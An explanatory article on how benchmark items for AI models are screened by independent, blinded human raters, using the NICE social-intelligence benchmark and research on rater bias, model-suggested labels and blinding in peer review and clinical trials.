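# Screening test items for AI models with independent, blinded raters

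## What raters check before a test item is used on AI models

Item screening means checking test questions before anyone relies on them. In AI research, the questions usually belong to a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Raters who did not write the questions score each one for what it measures, how clear it is and whether it is biased. The benchmark's developers then keep, rewrite or drop each question. The screening is blinded if the raters do not know how any model answered.

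The method comes from psychological and educational testing. Three American associations, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have published joint standards for tests since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. A handbook chapter, *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments* (2025), lists accuracy, clarity, accessibility and freedom from bias among the things item writers must attend to. Benchmark developers have adopted these practices unevenly. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

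### How a faulty item changes a score

An item is one question or task on a test, together with its reference answer and any answer options or scoring rule. The reference answer is the answer or ranking that the item's authors count as correct. NCME's *Assessment Glossary* defines an item more narrowly, as the task alone, but screening has to cover the answer too, because a well-written question with a wrong reference answer is still a bad item. The item pool is the full set of candidate items before the developers reject any. A construct is the ability or tendency that an item should measure. A rater is a person who judges the quality of items they did not write.

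The following invented item is meant to measure the ability to infer a feeling that someone has not put into words. Its reference answer is A.

> Sam tells his brother Leo that he has turned down a job abroad to stay near their mother. Leo asks if he is happy with that. Sam looks away and says, "It's done now." How does Sam most likely feel? (A) Regretful. (B) Delighted. (C) Amused.

A is the only unhappy feeling on the list, so a model could choose it as the odd one out without reading about Sam. Most people would miss this fault. The item then measures skill at guessing, and the model's score is too high. Balepur and colleagues check for this fault by showing models only the options. If the models still find the answer but guess a different question from the real one, the item contains a shortcut.

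A model can also score too low because it lacks an ability the item isn't meant to test. If developers ask for the reply in a strict data format so that a program can read it, a model that recognises Sam's regret but leaves out a bracket gets no credit. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required particular output formats, which can be difficult for models in themselves. In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) give the example of an arithmetic test that also demands verbal skill, and they call the resulting differences in scores construct-irrelevant variance. Construct drift occurs when writing or revision leads an item to measure something other than its intended construct.

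Replacing "Delighted" and "Amused" with "Relieved" and "Angry" fixes the odd-one-out problem but can introduce a second correct answer, because a man who has finally made up his mind might well feel relieved, look away and say the same words. A model that picks "Relieved" loses the point for a sensible reading that the item's writers did not foresee. This happens in real benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used knowledge test, has wrong options written by a language model. Balepur and colleagues found that these options lowered accuracy, as intended, but also left some questions with more than one correct answer.

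If the question were changed to "What should Leo say?" and the reference answer were "You did right, a son's place is near his mother," a model that identifies Sam's regret and suggests he think again would be marked down. A model that misses the regret but gives an answer that matches the writers' view of family duty would gain a point. The item would no longer be neutral, meaning free from bias and from value assumptions it does not need. An item that openly tests knowledge of family norms in a given culture does need an assumption about those norms.

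In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks. In most of them, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. One arithmetic problem, for example, first mentioned ten cattle stalls and later twenty. Balepur and colleagues audited twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that models were less accurate on items with several writing errors. Removing the items with writing errors also changed the ranking of models more than removing random items did, but this doesn't establish that the errors caused the difference. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out that the remaining items may also differ in content and difficulty, and that repairing the same items and running all the models again would be a better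 test.

When nearly every model fails an item, the item may simply be hard. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, gives other possible causes: ambiguous wording, a defensible alternative answer or a mistake in the answer key. The score alone seldom shows which cause applies, so someone has to read the item.

### Three meanings of "reliability"

One criterion raters use to score items is often called "reliability", a word that has at least two other meanings in testing.

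In *NICE*, a benchmark of social intelligence, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call an item reliable if its wording is clear, the ranking of its answer options is stable and a reader can make sense of the reference answer. A single rater can score this before any model has seen the item.

Reliability can also mean consistency among raters. Inter-rater agreement is how close the raters' scores for the same item are to one another, whereas inter-rater reliability is how well their scores distinguish between items, relative to the differences between raters. NCME describes inter-rater reliability more simply as consistency in rank order. If one rater gives three items 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2 and 3, they rank the items in the same order but don't agree on any score. The usual definitions concern raters who mark the work of test takers, and AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors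 of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the joint standards, treats variation among such raters as a source of error. In item screening, raters mark the questions instead, but variation among them is still a source of error.

The third meaning is the consistency of test scores. Lee and Harris define reliability broadly as how consistent scores stay when a measurement is repeated. For language models, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes between running the same prompt again, rewording the prompt, and changing the model's settings or version. Lin warns that retesting is still necessary even when temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's output, is zero, because outputs can still vary between calls and the provider may update the model without notice.

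Qi and colleagues did retest, running each of five models three times on all 137 items at temperature zero, for 2,055 calls in total. On the twelve communication items, 78.3% of the 60 model-item pairs were right all three times or wrong all three times, compared with the 25% they would expect by chance. This is good evidence that the scores repeat when the prompt stays the same, but it doesn't show how rewording the prompt would affect them.

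These kinds of reliability can come apart completely. Imagine an item with a wrong reference answer that every rater has overlooked. The raters agree perfectly, and a model that gives the better answer loses the point in every run, so its scores are perfectly consistent as well. The item is unreliable only in the first sense, and that is the sense that matters most when deciding whether to keep it. (Vendrow and colleagues use the word in yet another way, for a model that always or nearly always answers clear questions of some kind correctly.)

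### The NICE protocol, step by step

NICE stands for Norm, Interaction, Cognition, Experience. Its items are short written scenes set in Chinese contexts, each followed by candidate responses that the model must rank from best to worst. One scene is a first meeting, and one of the responses is to bow "at 180 degrees". The model gets the point only if its whole ranking matches the reference answer, so a model that reasonably disagrees about second and third place gets the same score as one that completely misunderstands the scene.

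Qi and colleagues first drew up a framework of 4 categories, 11 dimensions and 34 narrower abilities, with help from 23 experts. Two researchers, each with seven or eight years of experience in psychological research, then split the item writing. One wrote the scenes and questions, and the other wrote three to six candidate responses for each. The responses in each set ranged from fitting, through half-reasonable, to ones that ignored key information or overstepped a boundary. The researchers adapted 88 of the 137 items from existing material and wrote the other 49 from scratch.

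In the first round of screening, two internal raters with backgrounds in computer science and AI independently reviewed each item. They picked the best and worst response, which tested whether the intended ranking held up, and scored the item from 1 to 5 on validity (whether it measures the intended ability), reliability in the first sense above, and neutrality. The writers then revised the items using the raters' scores and comments.

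Ten more raters, with expertise in psychology and human–AI interaction, then scored the revised pool on the same criteria and scale. None of the twelve raters had helped write the items, and all were blinded to the later model results so that they wouldn't judge an item by which models got it right. The number of people who checked each item is stated for six of the eight other social benchmarks in the authors' comparison, and it is never more than eight.

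To be kept, an item had to score at least 3.5 on all three criteria, a threshold the authors set in advance. The writers revised items that fell short, and the raters who had given the low scores rescored the new versions in a third round. This continued until every remaining item passed. The final benchmark has 137 items. The authors ran the five models on 29 April 2026 but give no dates for the rating rounds.

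The paper gives two somewhat different versions of this procedure. In the main text, any score below the threshold sends an item back for revision. In the appendix, the internal round required revision only when both raters scored the item below 3.5 on some criterion. If one internal rater gives an item 3 for validity and the other gives it 5, the writers must revise it under the main text's rule, but under the appendix's rule the raters and writers discuss it until they reach a consensus or the item changes substantially. This difference matters because the discussion gives the writers a say in the verdict on their own work.

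The appendix adds "acceptable expert agreement" as a condition for keeping an item, without giving a figure, and mentions that the team replaced some items as well as revising them. Only the main text mentions the blinding and the return of revised items to the raters who had marked them down. The criteria also differ slightly. In the main text, reliability includes the accuracy of the reference answer, whereas the appendix requires only that the reference ranking be "interpretable", which is a weaker requirement. The appendix lists "unnecessary ambiguity" under neutrality, although unclear wording already counts against reliability, so two raters could record the same defect under different criteria.

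### What the published figures describe

The two most impressive numbers in the account of how NICE was built come from the earlier work on the framework, and neither measures the quality of NICE's items.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Kappa of 0.96 | Agreement between the people who coded the interviews with ten experts |
| I-CVI of 0.92, average CV of 19.11% | Ratings of the framework's components by 16 experts on a 4-point scale |
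| Means of 3.8 to 4.7, average CVs of 12% to 25% | Ratings of the items, averaged within each of the 11 dimensions |

Kappa measures how much raters agree, allowing for the matches they would reach by chance. The item content validity index (I-CVI) is the share of raters who give something a favourable score, usually 3 or 4 out of 4. Here, the 16 experts rated parts of a theory of social intelligence, not test items. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by their mean, so a larger CV means the raters' scores are more spread out.

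Qi and colleagues report means, standard deviations and CVs for the items themselves, but no chance-corrected coefficient of agreement. The lowest mean (3.8, for validity) and the highest (4.7, for neutrality) are both in the observational imitation dimension, which covers learning from how other people behave. These means are less informative than they appear because the writers kept revising items until they passed, a procedure that produces high final scores.

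The authors do not state whether the 3.5 threshold applied to an item's average or to each rater's score. The phrase "any sub-threshold score" suggests each rater's score, but the published coefficients of variation (CVs) suggest the average. If ten raters all give scores between 3.5 and 5, the CV cannot exceed about 19%. For validity, the average CV per item is 25% in adaptive learning and 22% in communication, so some of the final ratings must be below 3.5, unless the figures include ratings from before the last revisions. Most likely, an item passed on its average, even if an individual rater remained unconvinced.

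There is also no count of the items that the raters rejected or that the writers revised or replaced. The main text gives 137 as both the number of items the researchers developed and the number in the final benchmark, so the size of the original pool is unknown. The twelve raters may have caught dozens of bad items or hardly any.

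## Choosing the raters and writing the rating form

How many faults a panel finds depends on what its members know, whether they judge separately and which questions are on the form. Item writers are poor judges of their own items because they already know what they meant. A writer who pictured Sam as miserable will think that "looks away" makes this clear and may not notice that a stranger could read the gesture as relief.

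### Who should rate

Raters need to know the subject. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) calls it a mistake that an earlier version of Terminal Bench, a benchmark of computing tasks for AI agents, assigned reviewers at random. The reviewers had made tasks themselves and could tidy up a submission, but tidying doesn't fix a task based on a bad idea. Specialised language can also fool a reviewer from outside the field into approving weak work. Bercovich now wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have made one before.

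The second requirement exists because subject experts have blind spots too. Bercovich writes that they are good at finding problems but can rarely certify that a task is correct, since that means foreseeing every legitimate route to the answer and every way of getting credit without doing the work. Someone with a background in testing is more likely to notice that "Regretful" is the only unhappy option in the scene about Sam, but may not know whether the psychology behind the item is sound.

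Members of the group an item concerns can say whether the scene would happen that way and whether a word would offend. A bias review needs several members, because one can't speak for everyone. Qi and colleagues required their raters to have graduate training in psychology, computing or a related field, three years' experience and hands-on use of at least three AI tools. These criteria exclude most of the people whose daily lives the NICE scenes resemble. The item writers had to meet the same criteria, so writers and raters probably share some blind spots.

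People who qualify as experts can differ widely in how much they know. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, asked seven experts to rate 274 candidate statements for a questionnaire on whether an AI system shares its user's values. To qualify, an expert needed only one peer-reviewed publication on value alignment or on building psychological scales. The paper lists each expert's rating of their own expertise from 1 to 5. Three gave themselves at least 4 in both fields, and two gave themselves less than 4 in both. A larger panel reduces the effect of one person's errors, but it doesn't help with a fault that none of its members know enough to notice.

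### What "external" adds

External raters have no stake in the wording of the items, but they may have ties to the people who wrote them. Qi and colleagues invited their ten external raters themselves, and Hegemann and colleagues recruited unpaid raters through their professional network. A colleague may hesitate to fail a friend's work, or may have learned the same theory from the same teachers.

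Insiders are not always lenient. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers from the authors' organisation rated 30 programming tasks and judged six of them poor. But only one engineer rated each task, so we can't tell whether a second would have agreed. Developers who want more independent raters can pay them the same whatever their verdict, publish each rater's connection to the team, and ask someone else to choose them.

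### Scoring before discussion

Raters are independent if each records a score without knowing anyone else's. Discussion is useful after scoring, when it can reveal a fault that only one rater noticed. If raters talk before scoring, the most confident speaker can sway the others' scores.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions whose source documents may contradict one another. Members of the research group decided which candidates to keep and what kind of conflict each contained. A second reviewer then read everything the first had recorded before approving, changing or throwing out that review. Among the 800 records selected, the second reviewers left 673 first reviews unchanged and edited 127. Over a larger set of 1,454 records, kappa for the type of conflict was 0.92. That would be excellent for independent raters, but the paper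 calls it "verification consistency" because it measures how often a second person let the first person's judgement stand.

The second reviewers accepted every first review in three batches totaling 343 records. If these batches belong to the 800, as their sizes suggest, all 127 edits were made to the other 457 records, a rate of 28%. The first reviewers of those three batches may have been unusually good, or the second reviewers may have skimmed, and the kappa is high in either case.

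In a smaller check in the same paper, three reviewers separately judged the same 100 question-document pairs, with a kappa of 0.83. Each reviewer first saw a label chosen by a committee of language models, then accepted or replaced it. They replaced it in 27 of 300 ratings. This is better evidence than the second-reader figure, though seeing the same labels first may still have raised agreement.

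Raters who see a first judgement can agree more as a result. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites a 1993 experiment in which people who corrected a program's grammatical labels agreed more than people who labelled from scratch. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found higher agreement among annotators who saw suggested labels in one dataset and treated it as a possible sign of bias. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggestions were more accurate as well as more consistent, and they corrected many of the wrong ones. Even so, agreement among raters who saw the same suggestions is not independent evidence that the labels are right.

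The cleanest way to check a reference answer is to have another person answer the question without seeing it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) did this for the medical and legal benchmarks of the assistant Alice AI. A second expert answered each question without seeing the question writer's answer, and a third reviewed any disagreement. The reviewers for *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science questions, read the answer and the worked solution along with the question. A question stayed in the benchmark only if its writer and reviewer came to agree. That rule is strict, but a reviewer who has just read a persuasive solution is less likely to think of a different one.

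Developers should also publish how closely the raters agreed before discussing their ratings. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports this for 32 records of AI agents at work that two reviewers annotated separately. It also discloses that the second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results, though not the first reviewer's new annotations.

### The rating form

Each question on the form should cover one criterion. In NICE, a rating of 2 for reliability could mean that the item has a confusing sentence or a wrong answer, and the writers must read the comments to find out which.

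Each point on the scale also needs a description. Qi and colleagues define their three criteria but not the five scores, so one rater's 3 may be another's 4. For the version of the Sam item with the options "Regretful", "Relieved" and "Angry", a form might ask how well the scene supports the reference answer:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Another option fits the scene better |
| 2 | Another option fits equally well |
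| 3 | The reference answer fits best, but a careful reader could defend another |
| 4 | The reference answer fits best, and only a strained reading supports another |
| 5 | No other option fits |
| Cannot judge | I don't know enough to compare the options |

A rater who thinks Sam could just as well be relieved gives a 2, and the writers know what to fix. Without the last row, "Cannot judge", a rater who doesn't know enough to judge the item will probably choose 3, and nobody can distinguish that 3 from a considered one. "Cannot judge" also needs a clear definition. In *CUA-SWE*, many disagreements were about whether to mark something as "not observed" or "unknown". Developers should leave "Cannot judge" answers out of the average and count them separately. An item that gets several of them needs different raters.

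A comment box lets raters explain a low score. Hegemann and colleagues provided one for every statement. At the end, they also asked raters whether the pool had left out any part of the construct, which ratings of existing items can't show.

Each rater should see the items in a different random order. Raters read later items less freshly than the first ones, and *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that labels people have used recently come to mind more easily. Random order keeps these effects from falling on the same items for every rater, though it doesn't remove them.

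Finally, the form should include a few items with deliberate faults, such as a swapped reference answer, mixed with items known to be sound. These help identify raters who approve or object to everything. If a rater catches eight of ten planted faults, they may be missing roughly a fifth of similar faults in the real pool. The real share is higher if the planted faults are easier to spot than the real ones. Hegemann and colleagues used attention checks, response times and runs of identical answers to screen the members of the public who later tried the questionnaire, and removed 14.5% of the responses. They don't mention planted items, random order or a "cannot judge" option in their account of the expert ratings.

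### Pilot rounds and training

The raters test the form in a pilot round before using it on the whole pool. Each rater scores perhaps a dozen items alone, then they compare their scores and explain the differences. The developers then rewrite any question or scale point that the raters interpreted in different ways. The main round should use new items, because the raters now know one another's opinions of the old ones.

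In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) piloted a scheme for recording how research papers describe their annotators, the people who label data or judge model outputs. After long group discussions, at least two people coded each paper independently, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The independent codings still matched only 79.2% of the time.

Training raters can raise their agreement without making them more accurate. If a trainer tells them that looking away is a sign of regret, they may all give the Sam item a 5 and stop considering relief, even though the item still has the same fault.

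*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a team that revised its guidelines through repeated discussion. A new annotator joined in the third round and found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer's chance-corrected agreement with them was only 0.08 and 0.11. Perhaps the newcomer hadn't absorbed the guidelines, or perhaps the discussions had led the other two to adopt too narrow a definition. Planted items help here because their answers are known. If agreement rises after training but the raters don't catch more planted faults, the training has mainly taught them to agree with each other.

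### Language models as raters

Language models can read thousands of items more cheaply than any human panel. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use one for a first pass over questions, which leaves less for people to review. Bercovich finds AI very good at reviewing tasks, but adds that tasks get worse when their authors also use AI to respond to the feedback. Models can also raise trivial objections, as when one flagged a task as underspecified because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall.

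Models agree with people more on some criteria than on others. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, a committee of three models agreed well with people on whether the documents supported an answer's claims (kappa 0.78). The committee agreed less well with people on whether the answer handled the conflict between documents in the right way (kappa 0.41, compared with 0.67 between people). A developer who has checked a model on one criterion therefore can't assume it is reliable on the others.

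Many researchers skip the check. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks in which social scientists used a language model to measure a concept. The researchers didn't define the concept in 29 of the tasks and reported no validation for eight. Small changes to a prompt can also change the results unpredictably. If a model has to rate "clarity" without a definition, its ratings will reflect an implicit definition that the developers may never learn.

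Song, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)*, had both people and a model rate draft items. FALCON-AI is a questionnaire for university staff, not a test of AI models. Four experts rated its 43 draft items for clarity, relevance and necessity in separate video interviews. They hadn't seen the items beforehand and couldn't influence one another, although each gave their ratings in front of the researchers. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking then rated the same items. Including its scores raised agreement from 0.77 to 0.79 on clarity and from 0.85 to 0.87 on relevance, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.81 on necessity. These small changes suggest that ChatGPT scored the items much as the experts did, but they don't show that its scores were right.

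Song and colleagues call ChatGPT a supplement, yet they had four experts and used the necessity cut-off for a panel of five, 0.49. The cut-off applies to the content validity ratio, which runs from −1 if no rater calls an item essential to 1 if all do. An item that three of the four experts called essential has a ratio of 0.5 and passes. If ChatGPT's vote also counts, a "yes" raises the ratio to 0.6 and a "no" lowers it to 0.2, so its vote could exclude an item that most of the experts called essential.

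Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriMath*, compared a model's approval of mathematics questions with that of mathematics educators. Their system writes questions for the final year of school in Vietnam. The model that writes a question also checks it, under a different prompt, and must approve it three times in a row. With each of two models, the system produced an accepted question for 47 of 50 requests (94.0%). Educators who didn't know which model had written a question passed 56.8% of the 44 they reviewed from one model and 56.4% of the 39 from the other.

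The two sets of figures have different denominators, and the educators applied a broader standard. They judged 95.5% and 93.6% of the questions mathematically correct, but a question also had to score at least 4 out of 5 for both difficulty level and clarity. Much of the gap therefore comes from qualities that solving the problem doesn't test.

The educators also made mistakes. One question asks for the plane that passes through a given point and contains a given line. Two reviewers rated it mathematically correct, though they failed it for clarity. But options A (5x − 2y − 3z = 0) and C (−5x + 2y + 3z = 0) describe the same plane, so the question has two correct answers.

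Model raters can also inflate the scores of related models that later take the test. Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 sound items and, as a rater, rejects them as having wrong answer keys. A sibling model that misreads the same 20 would have scored 80% on the full pool but scores 100% on the 80 items that remain. An unrelated model that also misreads a fifth of the items, but not the same fifth, still scores about 80%. Model judges may also favour their own writing, a bias that Nguyen and colleagues note from earlier research.

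*SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on scanning probe microscopy, used four leading models to rate 200 of its automatically generated questions. The paper concludes from an average rating of 4.08 out of 5 that the questions are of "near-expert quality". However, the models' separate averages, which range from 3.86 for GPT-5.5 to 4.71 for Qwen 3.6 Max, have a mean of 4.28, not 4.08. The paper reports no expert scores for comparison, so its claim about expert quality is unsupported. GPT-5.5 is also one of the five models that Qi and colleagues tested, so if it had screened the NICE items, it would have helped select the questions used to test it.

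It is safer to use models to flag possible problems for people to investigate, provided those people record their own scores first. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), doctoral students received a preliminary AI-written review with each disputed question. Of the 196 questions that two students reviewed, 140 received the same verdict from both, but both students had already read the AI's review.

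### What papers report about their raters

Readers often can't tell how well a panel was prepared. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. Most of these tasks involved labelling data or judging model outputs rather than screening test items, but the same details matter for both.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
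|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Studies that used people to evaluate models reported fewer details than studies that built datasets. A language model extracted these figures, and it matched the agreed human coding about as well as the human coders matched one another. The true rates across the field may be lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. Some teams train their annotators without reporting it, so a missing detail doesn't prove that a team skipped the work.

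NICE fits the pattern because Qi and colleagues give their raters' qualifications and describe all twelve as "trained", but don't say what the training was.

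## Keeping raters from knowing how models performed

A rater who learns that a leading model chose "Relieved" for the Sam item will probably reread the scene for signs of relief and may then lower a score they had been happy with.

The second reading may be right, since "relieved" is a defensible answer and a model's choice of it is some evidence that the item has a fault. But a rater who knows how the model performed is likely to reread only the items with surprising results, so an equally ambiguous item that the model happened to get right keeps its high score. Blinding is meant to make raters examine every item equally carefully.

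### How results affect ratings

Raters who know that a strong model failed a sound item can mistake the item for a faulty one. Suppose models A and B each answer 300 of 400 sound items correctly, and B does equally well on the items A passes and the items A fails. Raters who have seen only A's results wrongly reject 20 of the 100 items that A failed. Removing these items raises A's score from 75% to 78.9% (300 of 380), but B's stays at 75% (285 of 380) because B had answered 15 of the 20 correctly. A now leads by almost four points, although the two models are equally good.

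A model's full answer can influence raters more than its score can. A fluent paragraph about how Sam has made peace with his decision gives raters an interpretation they might never have reached alone, and they may then find it hard to set aside. A good argument for "Regretful" can instead stop them from looking for alternatives. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the influence of the first answer a person sees.

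Some raters also have a stake in the scores. An employee of the company that makes model A benefits if the items that model A failed are removed. The benchmark's developers may want low scores, because a test that every leading model passes attracts little attention. Such interests can bias even honest raters, because many items are on the border between acceptable and faulty, and a preference can tip the decision without the rater noticing.

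### Hiding results and hiding names

Papers also use "blinded" for graders who aren't told which model wrote an answer. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 178 requests that people had sent to an online AI service for scientists. Three language models then graded the 1,602 runs with the models' names hidden. Hiding the names makes it harder for a grader to favour a company, though a model's style may still identify it. The graders still had to see the answers to grade them.

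*The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how language models invent details about their users, hid more from its annotator, who labelled 400 claims from models' responses to check an automated judge's labels. The annotator saw each claim, the user's request and three facts the user had revealed, but not the model's name or the judge's label or reasoning. This makes the comparison between annotator and judge fair, but the annotator still read model output.

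Raters who screen items need the scene, the question, the options and the reference answer, but not the models' answers. If they see that a model chose "Relieved", that could change how they read the scene, even if the model's name is hidden. A paper that reports "blinded evaluation" may have hidden only the names, so it is worth checking what the raters could see.

### Evidence from peer review

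In the closest experiment, Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) fabricated a report of a randomised trial in two versions, one with a positive main finding and the other with no difference between treatments. The methods sections were identical, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors. Both versions also contained deliberate errors. The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals to one of the versions, and 210 returned a review.

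| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The higher methods score can't reflect better methods, because the methods did not differ between versions. The last row is more worrying for item screening. Reviewers of the positive version found fewer than half as many errors, which suggests that a welcome result made them read less critically.

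*Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with a larger effect. Mahoney sent referees versions of a manuscript with the same introduction and methods but different results. Referees rated the methods and other qualities nearly twice as highly when the results were positive.

Button and colleagues explain how the same weakness can look serious or trivial depending on the result. Reviewers blame a small study's size if it finds no effect, but may be impressed if it finds one despite the small sample. Raters could likewise see a vague sentence in a test item as harmless when most models answer correctly, but as the reason for failure when most get it wrong.

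These experiments apply well to item raters in one respect, since raters and paper reviewers are both supposed to judge a method separately from its results. But we can't infer from them whether knowing how models performed would raise or lower an item's ratings. Reviewers of medical papers mostly prefer positive findings, but a rater might take a strong model's failure as a sign that the item is bad or that it is good and difficult.

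The remedy in peer review is to withhold the results. Button and colleagues announced a pilot at the journal *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers would decide on a paper from its rationale and methods alone. Their article was published at the start of the pilot, so it has no data on whether decisions improved.

### Evidence from suggested labels

People also tend to accept a model's answer when they see it before giving their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. In it, 410 crowdworkers labeled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. For each of 200 New York excerpts, mostly about health and vaccination, five annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends," a reason for getting vaccinated. A label counted if at least three of them chose it.

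One group of annotators worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text that said the suggestions came from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form. A majority vote endorsed 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators worked without help, and 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on the format. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. When the form highlighted the suggestions, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators endorsed rose from 8% to 38%.

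Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or applies them wrongly. For the same GPT-4 answers, the average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The largest gain for a single label was from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama 3.1 70B's answers also stayed the same, but its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was graded against labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

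GPT-4's suggestions helped to choose the assisted labels, so scoring GPT-4 against those labels can't show how well it performs. The higher F1 doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse, because GPT-4 may have noticed themes that unaided annotators missed. The suggestions would also have changed a study's findings. "Basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

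This evidence applies most directly to raters who choose or correct reference answers. If they first see a model's ranking of the responses to a NICE scene, the final reference ranking may move towards it and raise that model's score. The evidence applies less to a rating of clarity from 1 to 5, where the model hasn't proposed a number. The annotators were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be harder to sway.

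### Evidence from clinical trials

Clinical researchers have studied blinding for longer, with mixed results. In a trial, an outcome assessor decides, for example, whether a patient has improved. An assessor who knows which treatment the patient received may see the improvement they expect.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding and compared treatment effects using a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means that trials without blinding made the treatment look better. For example, if blinded assessors find that a treatment multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.70, a ratio of 0.86 means that unblinded assessors would find a figure of about 0.60.

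The ratio was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92) in three studies that made the comparison within the same trials. It was 0.82 in twelve studies that compared different trials, but trials without blinding may differ in other ways. In the one study that adjusted for such differences, the ratio was 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22), so there may have been no effect. The within-trial figure deserves the most weight, although it covers only 83 trials.

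*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) also compared two assessments of the same patients. It used 114 records of trials in which doctors and patients knew who received which drug, and both local investigators and central reviewers judged the outcome. For progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the ratio between the two sets of results was 0.95, a small bias in favour of the new drug. For the share of tumours that responded, the ratio was 1.00, or no bias.

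The comparison may understate the bias. According to the records, the central reviewers were clearly blinded in only 72 of the 114 cases. Many other trials used both kinds of assessor but published only one set of results, and the unpublished sets may have differed more.

The trials are a weaker parallel to item screening than the peer-review experiments are. An outcome assessor who knows a patient's treatment is like a grader who knows which model wrote an answer, and neither is judging whether the test itself is sound. But the trials do show that the effect of unblinding can be small and can vary with the outcome, so item ratings may not shift as much as the labels did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

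### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared ratings of test items made with and without knowledge of model results. No other published experiment seems to have done so either, so the case for blinding item raters rests on analogy.

An inexpensive experiment could test directly whether seeing a model's results influences raters. Researchers could take 100 items, plant faults in 20 of them and divide the raters at random into two groups. One group would see only the items, while the other would also be told that a leading model had failed half of them. The "failed" items would be chosen at random, so the failures would carry no information about quality. If the second group scored these items lower than the first group did, the difference would measure how much the results had influenced them. Comparing how many planted faults each group caught would show whether results also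 affect how carefully raters read. Researchers would need to tell the raters afterwards that the results were invented.

A further group could see the model's real answers. Real answers carry information, so this group might catch more planted faults than the blinded group, which would be a benefit to weigh against the bias.

### Locking ratings before running models

The simplest way to hide results from raters is to finish all ratings, including any rescoring of revised items, before any model takes the test. A rater who rescores an item after the models have run is no longer blinded in the same way.

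The developers then save every score and comment with the exact version of the item it refers to, and deposit a dated copy somewhere they can't alter it. This could be a public platform such as the Open Science Framework, which Button and colleagues mention as a place where researchers record their plans before collecting data. Later corrections go into a new file, so readers can compare it with the original.

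Developers often need an early run to check that their software can send a question and read the reply. They can use dummy items that will never enter the benchmark. If they must run models on real items during the rating period to meet a deadline, the person who runs them should keep the results from the raters and from anyone who writes to the raters, because even a casual remark that models do badly on an item is enough to break the blinding.

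### Withholding outputs that already exist

When developers recheck an old benchmark, models have already been tested on it, so the ratings can't come first. The developers can still hide the models' outputs from the people who correct the benchmark.

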